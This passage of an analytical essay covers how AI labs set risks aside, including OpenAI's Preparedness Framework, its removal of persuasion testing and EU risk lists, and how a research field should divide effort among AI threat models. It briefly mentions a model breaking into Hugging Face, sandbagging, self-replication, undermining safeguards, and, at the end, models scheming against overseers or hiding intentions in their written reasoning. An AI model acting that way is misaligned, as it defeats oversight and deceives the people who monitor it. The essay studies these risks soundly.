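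K. Brad Wray replied that what Gilbert describes is acceptance, because groups adopt such views in the light of their goals. Raul Hakli also treats these views as acceptances, and stresses that a group can choose them. A committee can settle its view by a vote, but nobody comes to believe something that way. Wray and Hakli's description fits a safety plan better, because it leads us to ask what purpose the group adopted the premise for and doesn't suggest that anyone is convinced of it.

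A group can accept something that none of its members believes. Suppose a committee of three votes on three threats. Each member thinks that exactly one threat is real, and each has a different one in mind. The committee votes two to one that each threat is absent. If it combines these decisions, it will plan on the premise that none of the threats is real, although every member thinks one is.

A person who plans against her beliefs has to keep suppressing her doubts, which reminds her that she has them. An organisation gets no such reminder, so a premise that all its members have come to doubt stays in the plan until somebody proposes a change. Each member may keep quiet because she thinks the others are still convinced. An organisation therefore needs a rule about when to review the premises it has accepted.

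A change in OpenAI's monitoring shows one way to write such a rule. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the models its staff were using and on its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, because it considered these the riskiest. It did not monitor all other work in which models used tools, and so was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, whose abilities it had underestimated. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. A stronger model therefore comes under monitoring without anyone having to notice that a run has become dangerous, provided that OpenAI judges the model's general ability correctly.

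### How OpenAI decides which dangers to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, contains an unusually explicit set of rules for leaving risks out. It covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company regularly tests its models for a dangerous capability, and prepares safeguards against it, if the risk meets five criteria:

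- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model in the area would produce harm on the scale above.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

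Three areas passed: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Only some of these criteria concern likelihood, and none sets a probability. "Plausible" comes closest, but it requires a path to the harm, not an estimate of how likely anyone is to take it. "Severe" also requires a plausible threat model and adds a requirement about the size of the harm. "Net new" concerns how much difference AI makes. The last criterion concerns whether people would have the time or means to respond. "Measurable" depends on the state of testing, not on the danger, so a risk could be likely and terrible and still fail that criterion.

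OpenAI has a practical reason to insist on measurement. Its stricter safeguards apply once a model crosses a threshold, so it needs a way to tell when that happens. But a danger may get less protection simply because nobody knows how to test for it. A developer may also have little incentive to invent a test that would bring new restrictions on its own products.

For this reason the framework has a middle status, the "research category", for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. There are five:

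- acting for long periods without human direction;
- sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests;
- surviving and copying itself without human help;
- undermining safeguards;
- helping people to make nuclear or radiological weapons.

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these, and to publish summaries where it can. It also lists possible responses. If a model is sandbagging, for instance, OpenAI may find a way around the sandbagging or assume the highest score the model could plausibly have reached.

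OpenAI stopped tracking the risk from nuclear weapons in 2025 and gave several reasons. One was that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, which makes an attack less likely. It also said that nobody can fully study the subject without access to classified information, which makes the risk harder to measure but not less likely. If OpenAI got that access, the second reason would disappear and the first would remain, so someone reviewing the decision needs to know how much each reason counted.

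The rules for review are looser than the criteria. OpenAI says it will review both kinds of category "periodically", without giving an interval, and will review the tracked ones again if it learns something significant. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, receives the reviews of the research categories and may recommend changes. OpenAI's listed response to a model that can survive and copy itself is to start tracking that ability, but OpenAI does not say what finding would lead it to do so.

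### The removal of persuasion

The same revision dropped persuasion, which OpenAI had also tracked, and did not make it a research category. OpenAI justified this by saying that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks do not fit its criteria, but it did not say which criterion they fail. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists what the company would rely on instead, including its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop testing models before release for their power to manipulate people.

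This resembles Google DeepMind's decision to set aside structural risks, since a company can believe a danger is real and still think others are better placed to deal with it. However, it matters which criterion persuasion failed to meet. If the only problem was that persuasion is hard to measure, it should have become a research category, as nuclear weapons did. Leaving it out altogether makes sense only if OpenAI thought that persuasion could not contribute to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, or that its framework was the wrong place to work on it.

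Several specialists objected. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said it ignored people for whom persuasion may be especially dangerous, such as children or those under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies ceasing to prioritise a risk just as their systems approach it. But a safety researcher at another organisation, who asked to remain anonymous, thought the change reasonable. He said that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a weapon or a cyberattack.

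The critics can also appeal to OpenAI's last criterion, because persuasion may be hard to reverse once it has worked. Suppose a campaign run with AI swings a national election. By the time investigators uncover it two months later, the winners are in office and can pass laws and perhaps replace the investigators. The harm was slow, but it may well be irremediable. OpenAI's better answer is that few manipulated elections would cause harm on the scale the framework covers. It could also answer that people can change their minds again. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, but that helps with false beliefs more than with a lost election.

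Even if that answer succeeds, the objection still applies to OpenAI's alternative of watching for misuse after release. This is good enough only if the company can catch a campaign before it does lasting damage. OpenAI's approach relies on the premise that it can, but the framework lists no observation that would lead the company to give up that premise.

### A list that companies cannot shorten

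The European Union took a different approach in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must look for large-scale risks of any kind, but they must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The requirement to assess harmful manipulation was in doubt during drafting. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some Members of the European Parliament were worried because the latest draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

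OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The document covers the same four risks and sets a lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI (2026) released it, the company said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. So OpenAI now leaves manipulation out of the *Preparedness Framework* but includes it for legal compliance. It can do this consistently, as Bratman's builder could, without anyone at OpenAI having changed their mind about how dangerous persuasion is.

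A fixed list addresses Bogen's worry, since a company can't drop a risk from it when the risk becomes inconvenient. But the list can't make anyone good at assessing that risk. OpenAI defines three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach there "exploratory". The company still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A list also gives less guidance than criteria do about risks not on it. If a company leaves out a risk because it fails a stated criterion, outsiders know what evidence would justify including it.

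The newer document handles review better than the older one. When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it has to record its justification, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". These review conditions play the role of the condition *q* in Paglieri's account of acceptance. OpenAI also commits to considering every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, and to reassessing the whole framework at least once a year. Events such as a serious incident or further training that changes a model's abilities should prompt an earlier review if the EU's rules cover that model.

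How often to review an assumption depends on how fast the risk could grow. Suppose a laboratory gives a threat a 2% chance, may ignore it up to 4%, and would double its estimate every six months if it kept reassessing the threat. If it reviewed the assumption yearly, its next estimate would be 8%, and it would have spent half a year relying on an assumption it should have dropped. A review every six months would take place just as the estimate reached the limit.

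OpenAI's revision came late by its own standard. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced that update on 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might already have reached that level. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that would build on the framework and cover training as well as release.

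The old framework stayed in use, and OpenAI applied its Critical threshold to Astra on 1 September. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for written safety arguments during training and said a framework to codify them was still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the 2025 framework by early December, so the removal of persuasion seems to stand.

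### What to write down

A laboratory that sets a risk aside can save its later staff much guesswork with a record of half a page. Suppose an imaginary laboratory is deciding whether to test its models for political persuasion before release. The tests would cost 2 units of effort a year. A successful campaign to swing an election would do 100 units of harm, and the tests would let the laboratory prevent half of it. By the rule for premises, it may skip the tests if the chance of such a campaign is below 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. Its record might look like this:

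| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the next 12 months, nobody will use our model to change the result of a national election before we detect and stop the campaign. |
| Sense | We take this as a premise. We don't believe that such campaigns are impossible, and we continue to look for them. |
| Credence that the claim is false | Five people wrote down estimates before discussing them: 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 10%. The median is 2%, and our limit is 4%. |
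| Task | Choosing the tests a model must pass before release. The premise does not cover the monitoring budget or public statements about safety. |
| Review conditions | A controlled trial finds that talking to the model changes how at least 5% of people intend to vote, and the change lasts a month. We find a campaign of any size that ran for more than two weeks before we noticed it. Someone develops an equally good test for less than 1 unit. Six months pass. |
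| Responsible | The head of misuse investigations, or the chief security officer if that post is vacant. Either may order the tests while a review is under way. |

The five estimates show that the laboratory has accepted the premise even though not everyone in it agrees. The colleague who wrote 10% would prefer to run the tests, but she can go along with the decision without pretending to agree. If the record gave only the median, a later reader might think she was confident in the premise.

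A review condition should be an event that comes before the disaster. "We discover that our model swung an election" would be useless, because by then the harm has happened and may be permanent. A small campaign that went unnoticed for two weeks is a better warning, since it shows that detection is slower than the laboratory assumed. The condition about price is independent of how likely the threat is. If the test costs 1 unit, the limit falls to 1 ÷ 50, or 2%, so at any lower cost the laboratory could no longer justify skipping the test at its present estimate.

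The laboratory will never learn that its model changes votes if nobody runs the trial, so it should either pay for one or choose a condition that its staff would notice in their ordinary work. No list of conditions will cover every surprise, but a right to request a review would let staff act on evidence that the list omits. OpenAI has a similar provision that lets any employee raise concerns about how it carries out its framework.

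Responsibility for a set-aside risk can lapse without anyone deciding that it should. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. Whichever account is right, a laboratory that reorganises needs to know which of its set-aside risks no longer have anyone responsible for them. It can find out quickly only if the record for each risk names the post responsible and a substitute.

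## Why a research field should not all work on the likeliest problem

A laboratory may keep good records of the risks it has set aside and still not notice that every other laboratory has set aside the same ones. If all researchers work on the problem they think most likely, and they agree on which one that is, nobody works on the others. Philosophers of science have studied the similar question of how scientists should divide themselves among rival theories and methods.

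### Kitcher's argument

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines that chemists in 1787 could measure exactly how well the evidence supported two theories: the old theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. The phlogiston theory leads by 51% to 49% until Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, the whole profession changes sides as soon as the news spreads. Each chemist has behaved reasonably, but anyone in charge of the profession would have wanted people working on both theories while the evidence was so evenly balanced.

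Kitcher thinks a field can benefit from dissenters even when the evidence strongly favors one side. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift required a force strong enough to move the continents, and in the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have proved that there was none. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory anyway. Geology was better off because they did, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

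Du Toit could have pursued the theory without believing it, but Kitcher thinks this only partly explains how he could have been reasonable. A scientist who just wants to have true beliefs herself should both believe and pursue the more likely theory, because work on a false theory tends to produce more false beliefs. Pursuing the less likely theory makes sense only if she cares about what the whole community finds out and takes account of what her colleagues are doing. Kitcher calls such scientists "altruistically rational".

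### Four people and two methods

Suppose four chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. Method A is to study X-ray photographs, and method B is to build models and guess. At most one method can work on this molecule. There is a 60% chance that it is A, a 30% chance that it is B, and a 10% chance that neither works. If a method can work, each person using it has an independent 50% chance of finding the answer. With *n* people on a method, the chances of success are

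A: 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ)

B: 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ)

Since both methods can't succeed, the group's overall chance is the sum of the two.

| People on A | People on B | Success through A | Success through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 56.25% | 0% | 56.25% |
| 3 | 1 | 52.5% | 15% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 45% | 22.5% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 30% | 26.25% | 56.25% |
| 0 | 4 | 0% | 28.1% | 28.1% |

The fourth person on A makes a difference only if A can work and the other three all fail, so she adds just 3.75 percentage points to the group's chance of success. She would add 15 by moving to B. Moving her would be worthwhile as long as B had more than a 7.5% chance of being the right method. In a group of ten, that threshold for moving one person falls to about 0.12%, so larger fields should look into less likely methods.

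The argument for dividing the work assumes that the first person to try a method adds the most. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people use them. If neither of two methods could succeed with fewer than three people, splitting four people three–one would waste one person's work, and splitting them two–two would waste everyone's. A very small field may therefore be right to concentrate on one thing.

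Dividing a field also delays the benefits of committing to the right theory. Suppose a field that works only on the likelier of two theories gains 10 units if that theory is true and loses 10 if it is false. A divided field has a 50% chance of settling the dispute, which is worth 6 units, and otherwise gains nothing, so dividing is worth 3 units on average. Committing is worth an average of 1 unit if the theory has a 55% chance of being true, and 8 units if it has a 90% chance. On these figures, the field should divide until one theory is more than 65% likely.

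### Rewards that divide the labour

A chemist working alone would have a 30% chance of success with A and 15% with B. If all four think only about this comparison, they all choose A. Kitcher argues that ambition can lead them to a better result. Suppose there is a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. With all four on A, the method has a 56.25% chance of success, so each chemist has a 14.1% chance of the prize. One of them switches to B because it raises her chance to 15%. The three still on A now have a 17.5% chance each, and any one of them who joined her would have only 11.25%. If she returned to A, her chance would fall back to 14.1%. Nobody has a reason to move again, and the group has reached one of the two best splits without trying to.

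Ambition is less useful when a method has little chance of succeeding until several people work on it, because a researcher who switches to it alone gains nothing. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help in such cases by moving a whole team at once.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, examines science's actual reward system. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, and a rival who finishes a week later gets little or none. Strevens argues that this allocates people efficiently among research programmes when a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society. Suppose that both A and B could work. If B's users received full credit even after A's users had published the structure, too many people might choose B and merely repeat the discovery. Under the priority rule, B's users receive full credit only if they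 publish first.

Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume that scientists know how many people are using each method and how each method's chance of success depends on that number. In the project description *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two of the models' key assumptions and got very different behaviour. They concluded that the models do not show that the priority rule will produce the best division of labour. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, adds that the case for the rule assumes that other scientists could repeat the winners' results. But the rule discourages anyone from trying. That is a serious fault if one team reports that a danger is absent and everybody else relies on the report.

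### Followers and mavericks

Most research is not a race to a single answer, so *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists exploring a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square represents one way of studying a topic, with its own question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. The height of a square represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills, and each scientist can see only the adjacent squares.

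Weisberg and Muldoon compared "followers", who prefer squares that others have already found fruitful, with "mavericks", who avoid squares that anyone has visited. A group of 400 mavericks explored 90% of the two hills in 200 turns, while 400 followers explored only 17% in 1,000 turns. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the figure to 28%, a larger increase than the mavericks seemed able to account for by themselves. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers. Since it probably costs more to be a maverick, they thought the ideal community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

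Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found mistakes in the program. One was a single wrong symbol, which let followers move to a visited square of the same height as their own when they should have moved only to a higher one. On flat ground, a lone follower would take a step and then return to the square it had just left, over and over. After this was corrected, groups of 100 followers always found both hilltops, in about the same time as mavericks, and adding mavericks no longer made the followers more productive.

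Alexander and colleagues also tried groups in which everyone used the same strategy. When 100 scientists all steered away from whoever was nearest, they found both hilltops in 41 turns on average, compared with 42 for scientists who ignored one another and 54 for mavericks. These results undermine the claim that a field needs people who choose their work in different ways. They don't refute Kitcher's claim that people should do different work, since even scientists who ignore one another will explore different areas if they start in different places.

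Copying colleagues' improvements sped up progress on smoother landscapes, but it made no difference to the quality of the results on more irregular ones, where the value of one idea depends on many others. Scientists usually can't tell in advance which kind of landscape they are on.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, noticed another problem in Weisberg and Muldoon's own figures. Groups made up entirely of mavericks did better than any mixture of mavericks and followers. She blamed this partly on the followers, who spent much of their time repeating what others had done. Researchers can follow someone's lead without repeating their work, as the economist John Hicks did after John Maynard Keynes published his *General Theory*. Thoma replaced followers with "extractors", who look for unvisited squares close to other people's best discoveries, and mavericks with "explorers",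 who try to get as far as they can from others' work.

Groups of explorers did best for most of the simulation when her scientists could see and move only one square at a time, but mixed groups did best when the range was three squares or more. At a range of ten squares, the extractors in mixed groups were more than four times as productive as the explorers, but groups without explorers made slower progress. A field that judged its members only by their own discoveries might therefore get rid of explorers who were helping everyone else.

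However, progress slowed again when everyone could see and reach the whole grid. Thoma thinks this was because the extractors neglected the lower hill as soon as somebody found the higher one.

### When exploration ends too early

Zollman (2007) found that sharing results can also make a group less reliable. In his model, scientists choose between two options and learn about an option only if somebody tries it. For example, six doctors might have an old drug that cures 50% of patients and a new one that cures 50.1%. They know the old drug's rate, but think the new one's could be either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a hunch, gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better, and then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she talks to. If all six come to prefer the old drug, they stop collecting evidence about the new one and never discover their mistake.

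This can easily happen, because the new drug will cure fewer than 500 of 1,000 patients about 46% of the time. If everybody sees every result, a few unlucky ones can lead all six doctors to abandon the new drug at once. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each hears only from her two neighbours, somebody is more likely to keep using it long enough to find out that it is better. Zollman's less connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right.

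Stubbornness has a similar effect. Doctors who start with very strong opinions need more bad results to change their minds, so between them they go on testing both drugs. But if they are very stubborn and also hear from few colleagues, they may never agree. A group does best if its members disagree long enough to test the alternatives and then reach agreement.

Research on stomach ulcers shows what can happen when disagreement ends too soon. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer published a study of stomach samples from over 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria lived in the stomach. He had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacteria clearly. The study was so convincing that most researchers gave up the bacterial theory for about twenty years, until Marshall and Warren took it up.

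Zollman's result doesn't justify telling researchers to talk to one another less, because the advantage of less communication depends on the numbers used in the model. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model with other numbers. If the new drug cured 51% of patients, six doctors in a ring did only about two percentage points better than six who shared everything. At 53% the advantage disappeared. It was also tiny in large groups, even with Zollman's original cure rates. Groups of 100 who shared everything were right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average to agree, while those in a ring were always right but took 1,977 rounds.

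Rosenstock and colleagues think there are always better ways to avoid a premature consensus, such as recruiting more people or collecting more data. If neither is possible, some people can test an option they don't currently favour, while everyone continues to share results. Temporary disagreement helped across the models they considered, while poor communication helped only in some. They warn that the models are too simplified to show how a particular community should organise itself. The same caution applies to using Kitcher's model to decide how many people should leave the likeliest problem.

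### What a choice of topic says about belief

All four chemists can agree that A is twice as likely as B to be the right method and still send one chemist to work on B. She chooses B because the other three are already using A. Sending two chemists to B would work equally well, so even an equal split wouldn't show that anyone thought the methods equally promising. Similarly, someone who thinks B is likelier might choose A because too many people are already working on B.

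A researcher may take up an AI threat model because hardly anyone else is working on it, as Fleisher's entomologist did with her theory about moths, or set aside one that worries her because plenty of capable people are already working on it. Neither decision shows what she believes, and working on a threat commits her only to accepting it for her research.

A newcomer may mistake these choices for judgements about which threat is likeliest. If he sees three people working on A and one on B, he may conclude that experts favour A by three to one and join the majority. If others reason the same way, nearly everybody will end up on A, and the field could lose the benefits of dividing its work. Researchers can help prevent this by saying how likely they think each threat is, as well as which one they are studying and why.

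Choosing a topic because others have neglected it requires some coordination. If all four chemists expect the others to choose A, they may all choose B, and their chance of success will be only 28%. They can do better, even without talking to one another, if each tosses two coins and chooses B only when both land heads. The group then has about a 63% chance of success, less than the 67.5% of a planned split but more than the 56% if everyone chose A.

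The premise that somebody else is working on a problem can also become false. If the only person on B leaves for another job, the group's chance drops to 52.5%. One of the remaining three could raise it to 60% by taking her place, but only if they notice she has gone. A laboratory that sets a threat aside because another organisation is dealing with it should check from time to time that this is still true.

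### Where the comparison with science fails

Kitcher's argument applies most directly to rival ways of dealing with one threat, or to rival explanations of how one disaster would happen. It needs more care when the choice is between different threats, because they do not rule each other out as the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's do. One AI system could help terrorists make a weapon in the same year that another escapes its developer's control.

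Suppose A and B are now independent threats, with a 60% and a 30% chance of being real. Either would be a catastrophe, and each person who works on a real threat has an independent 50% chance of finding a way to prevent it. If all four people work on A, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

(1 − 0.6 × 0.5⁴) × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 67%

If one of them works on B instead, it is

(1 − 0.6 × 0.5³) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 79%

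A two–two split also gives 79%, so the best ways to divide the group are the same as before. But if the safety researchers all work on A and succeed, there is still a 30% chance of catastrophe from B, whereas the chemists lose nothing by ignoring B if A works, because they then have the structure.

Evidence that threat A is real is no reason to dismiss threat B, and it may even make B more likely if both depend on alignment being hard. Rival theories in chemistry are different, because strong evidence for one gives chemists good reason to abandon the other, so their disagreement should eventually end. If a frightening discovery about A led a field to move everyone to work on A, the field could be right about A and B could still cause a disaster.

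Solving one problem also doesn't finish the work, whereas everyone looking for the structure of the molecule can stop once somebody finds it. If three people solve A while one is still working on B, there is a 15% chance that B is real and that she will fail to prevent it. If the other three join her, that chance falls to about 2%.

For the same reason, the priority rule is a poor way to reward work on different threats. A second discovery of the same structure is worth little, but preventing a second catastrophe may be worth as much as preventing the first. Credit for prevention is also hard to assign, since people may never know whether the catastrophe would have happened.

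Finally, the chemists' answer is worth the same to them whichever method produces it, but threats can differ greatly in how much harm they would do. Suppose A would do 1 unit of harm and B would do 10, and the harms add up. With three people on A and one on B, the expected loss is 0.075 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 ≈ 1.6 units. With one on A and three on B, it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.0375 × 10 ≈ 0.7 units, the lowest of any split. So three of the four should work on B, even though they all think it is half as likely as A.

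## Dividing effort among disputed threat models

With four people and two threats, a planner can compare every possible split, but a field with a thousand people and dozens of threat models needs a general rule. Its members also disagree about how serious each threat is, so they need a way to combine their opinions.

### A rule for dividing the work

The simplest rule assumes that returns to effort are logarithmic. Each doubling of the effort on a threat does the same good, so going from 10 people to 20 helps as much as going from 20 to 40. Each threat has a weight *w*, which is the product of the probability that it is real, the harm it would do, and its tractability, the fraction of that harm that a given proportional increase in effort prevents. If *x* people work on a threat, the benefit is *w* ln *x*, and one more person adds about *w*/*x*.

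If one more person would do more good on threat A than on threat B, somebody should move from B to A. The division is best when nobody can do more good by moving, so for three threats

*w*₁/*x*₁ = *w*₂/*x*₂ = *w*₃/*x*₃

Each threat's share of the effort is therefore its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose threats A, B and C are equally severe and have weights of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.02, which add up to 0.52. A gets about 58% of the effort (0.30 ÷ 0.52), B about 38% and C about 4%.

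These shares depend heavily on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured for AI safety. If the benefit grows with the square root of effort, returns diminish more slowly and the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, so C gets only 0.3%. If the remaining harm is inversely proportional to effort, returns diminish faster and the shares are proportional to the square roots of the weights, so C gets 12%. A's share varies much less, from 48% to 69%. People who agree completely about an unlikely threat could still differ by a factor of 40 over how much effort it should get if they assume different curves.

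The logarithm ln *x* also falls without limit as *x* approaches 0, so a planner who follows the rule can never leave a threat out altogether. A more realistic formula for the benefit is *w* ln(1 + *x*/5), which is zero when nobody works on the threat and grows like the logarithm when many people do. One more person then adds about *w*/(*x* + 5). With 100 people, the best division is 61 on A, 39 on B and nobody on C. The first person on C would add 0.02 ÷ 5 = 0.0040, whereas one more on A or B would add 0.0045. On these figures a planner should set C aside, though she still thinks it may be real.

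The logarithmic rule describes how the whole field should divide its effort, which may be very different from how one funder should divide hers. Suppose 70 people already work on threat A, 30 on B and none on C, and a new funder can hire ten more. A should have about 63 of the 110 people, so it already has too many. The funder should hire six people for B and four for C, and so spend 40% of her money on a threat with 4% of the weight.

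### When two camps disagree

Suppose a second camp of researchers agrees about A and B but gives C a weight of 0.40. Under the rule, this camp would put 44% of the effort (0.40 ÷ 0.90) into C. The field could average the two camps' weights and apply the rule once, or let each camp divide half the effort according to its own weights.

| Division | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First camp alone | 58% | 38% | 4% |
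| Second camp alone | 33% | 22% | 44% |
| Average the weights | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| Half the budget each | 46% | 30% | 24% |

Averaging suits a single planner who doesn't know which camp is right. If she thinks both are equally likely, her expected weight for C is (0.02 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.21. The expected benefit of any division depends only on the expected weights, so using them in the rule does the most good on average.

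But averaging doesn't give the camps equal influence. The second camp's weights add up to 0.90 and the first camp's to 0.52, so the result is the same as giving the second camp 63% of the budget. The camp that sees more danger gets more influence, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. If the second camp claimed a weight of 0.78 for C instead of 0.40, the average would be 0.40 and the camp would get the division it wanted. The first camp can't get its preferred division by understating its weight for C, because even a weight of zero would lower C's share only from 30% to 29%.

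A very alarming view can dominate the average even if hardly anyone believes it. Suppose the planner is 99% sure that the first camp is right, but gives a 1% chance to a view that sets C's weight at 40. Her expected weight for C is then about 0.42, and C gets 46% of the budget. This is a milder form of Pascal's mugging. She could reduce the problem by using the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two weights. For the original two camps this is √(0.02 × 0.40) ≈ 0.09, which gives C 15%. But the geometric mean doesn't maximise expected benefit, and it gives C nothing if either camp sets C's weight at zero.

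Splitting the budget limits how much anyone can gain by exaggerating, because no camp controls more than its half. Grant-makers use a similar approach that Open Philanthropy called worldview diversification, which means putting substantial money behind each of several views the funder finds plausible, rather than only the most plausible one. The best argument for splitting is that the camps may have no common scale. If one camp counts deaths and the other counts damage to democracy, an average of their weights is meaningless, but each camp can still divide its own money by its own weights. Splitting also keeps skilled people in each area in case opinion changes.

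Deciding what counts as a camp is hard, though. If the second camp split into two groups with identical opinions and each got a third of the budget, C's share would rise from 24% to 31% without anyone changing their mind. A dispute over *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), which polled people at a summit on existential risk, shows that this problem arises in practice. One commenter thought the guests mostly shared one outlook, which he guessed accounts for about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another named five other groups, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. A funder who accepted that list would have six camps to fund and would have to decide whether to give each a sixth of the budget.

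Splitting the budget also leads to a different result if each camp responds to the other's spending. The second camp sees that the first is already paying for A and B, so it puts nearly all of its half into C. The first camp would like less spent on C, but it can only withdraw its own money. It ends up spending 30% of the total budget on A and 20% on B, while the second camp adds 3% to A and 2% to B and spends 44% on C. These are the totals the second camp wanted. To keep C at 24%, the camps would have to agree on the totals in advance.

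With either method, a planner may count the same opinion twice. Suppose members of the first camp privately thought C's weight was 0.01 but raised it to 0.02 out of respect for the second camp. Averaging 0.02 with 0.40 then counts the second camp's opinion again. Double counting also occurs if two camps that look independent both got their figures from the same memo. Asking people for their estimates before they talk to each other would help.

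It may be better to spend some of the money on finding out who is right. If a study could settle C's weight before the field committed its budget, C would get either 4% or 44% instead of a compromise of 30%. Under the logarithmic formula, with each camp equally likely to be right, knowing the correct weight improves the expected result by about 0.080. Giving up a fraction *c* of the budget lowers the expected result by 0.71 × ln(1/(1 − *c*)), where 0.71 is the sum of the averaged weights. The gain and the loss are equal when *c* is about 0.11, so the field could reasonably spend up to a tenth of its budget on a study that was sure to settle the question, though few studies are sure to do so.

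### Teams, skills and shared work

The rule treats effort as if planners could divide it into pieces of any size. If a laboratory has 50 safety researchers, C's 4% is two people. If a team needs five people to get anything done, those two will waste their time, and the laboratory should round up to five or down to none. Five people would be 10% of its effort, the right share for a weight of about 0.056. C's weight is only 0.02, so the laboratory should probably round down. But if ten such laboratories all round down, the field loses 20 people's work on C, enough for four teams of five, which the laboratories would do better to fund together.

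Some evidence suggests that this problem is common. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists how important various areas of technical research were and whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The specialists rated eight areas as very important but not tractable on that budget. Most were in security engineering, such as controlling access to models, and the others involved understanding how models reason and what they know. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. A planner therefore can't treat tractability as fixed, because it may be close to zero for $10 million and high for $100 million.

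People are also harder to move than money, since a specialist in computer chip security can't easily become a virologist. When the field is close to the best division, an extra unit of work does the same amount of good on every threat, so each person should work wherever she is most productive. If a virologist gets five times as much done on biological threats as on anything else, she should work on them even if they already have their full share. The rule for dividing effort is more useful for deciding whom to train, since a field can change its mix of skills over several years.

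Some work helps against several threats at once. If a project is 70% as effective as a specialised project against each of two threats, it is worth 1.4 specialised projects. Jha and colleagues give the example of filtering a model's training data, which may address both fears of a takeover and worries about social harms without making the model much less useful. Outside testing of models seems to serve both concerns too, but they warn that "testing" covers very different things. An auditor could check whether a model can copy itself when the public was worried about racial bias, or the reverse. A funder who counts testing towards both threats should make sure that the tests cover both.

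### Work that reduces one threat and worsens another

Work meant to reduce one AI risk can increase another. Researchers who worry about misinformation may want language models to "hallucinate" less, meaning to state fewer false things with confidence. But Jha and colleagues point out that researchers who fear competent, misaligned systems may object, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is more competent. If it also becomes more aware of its own situation, it may be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately failing their tests.

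It is unclear how much this matters. A model that stops inventing court cases does not obviously get better at noticing that it is being tested. Jha and colleagues propose that researchers measure how often methods for reducing hallucination also improve the abilities needed for scheming, but they have no figures yet.

They also describe a case that seems more worrying, in which developers train a model to write out its reasoning in ways that users find acceptable. This may make the model more pleasant to use, but it may also teach the model to hide its intentions without changing its underlying behaviour. People who want a reliable product would see progress, even though people who rely on reading the model's reasoning would lose a warning sign.

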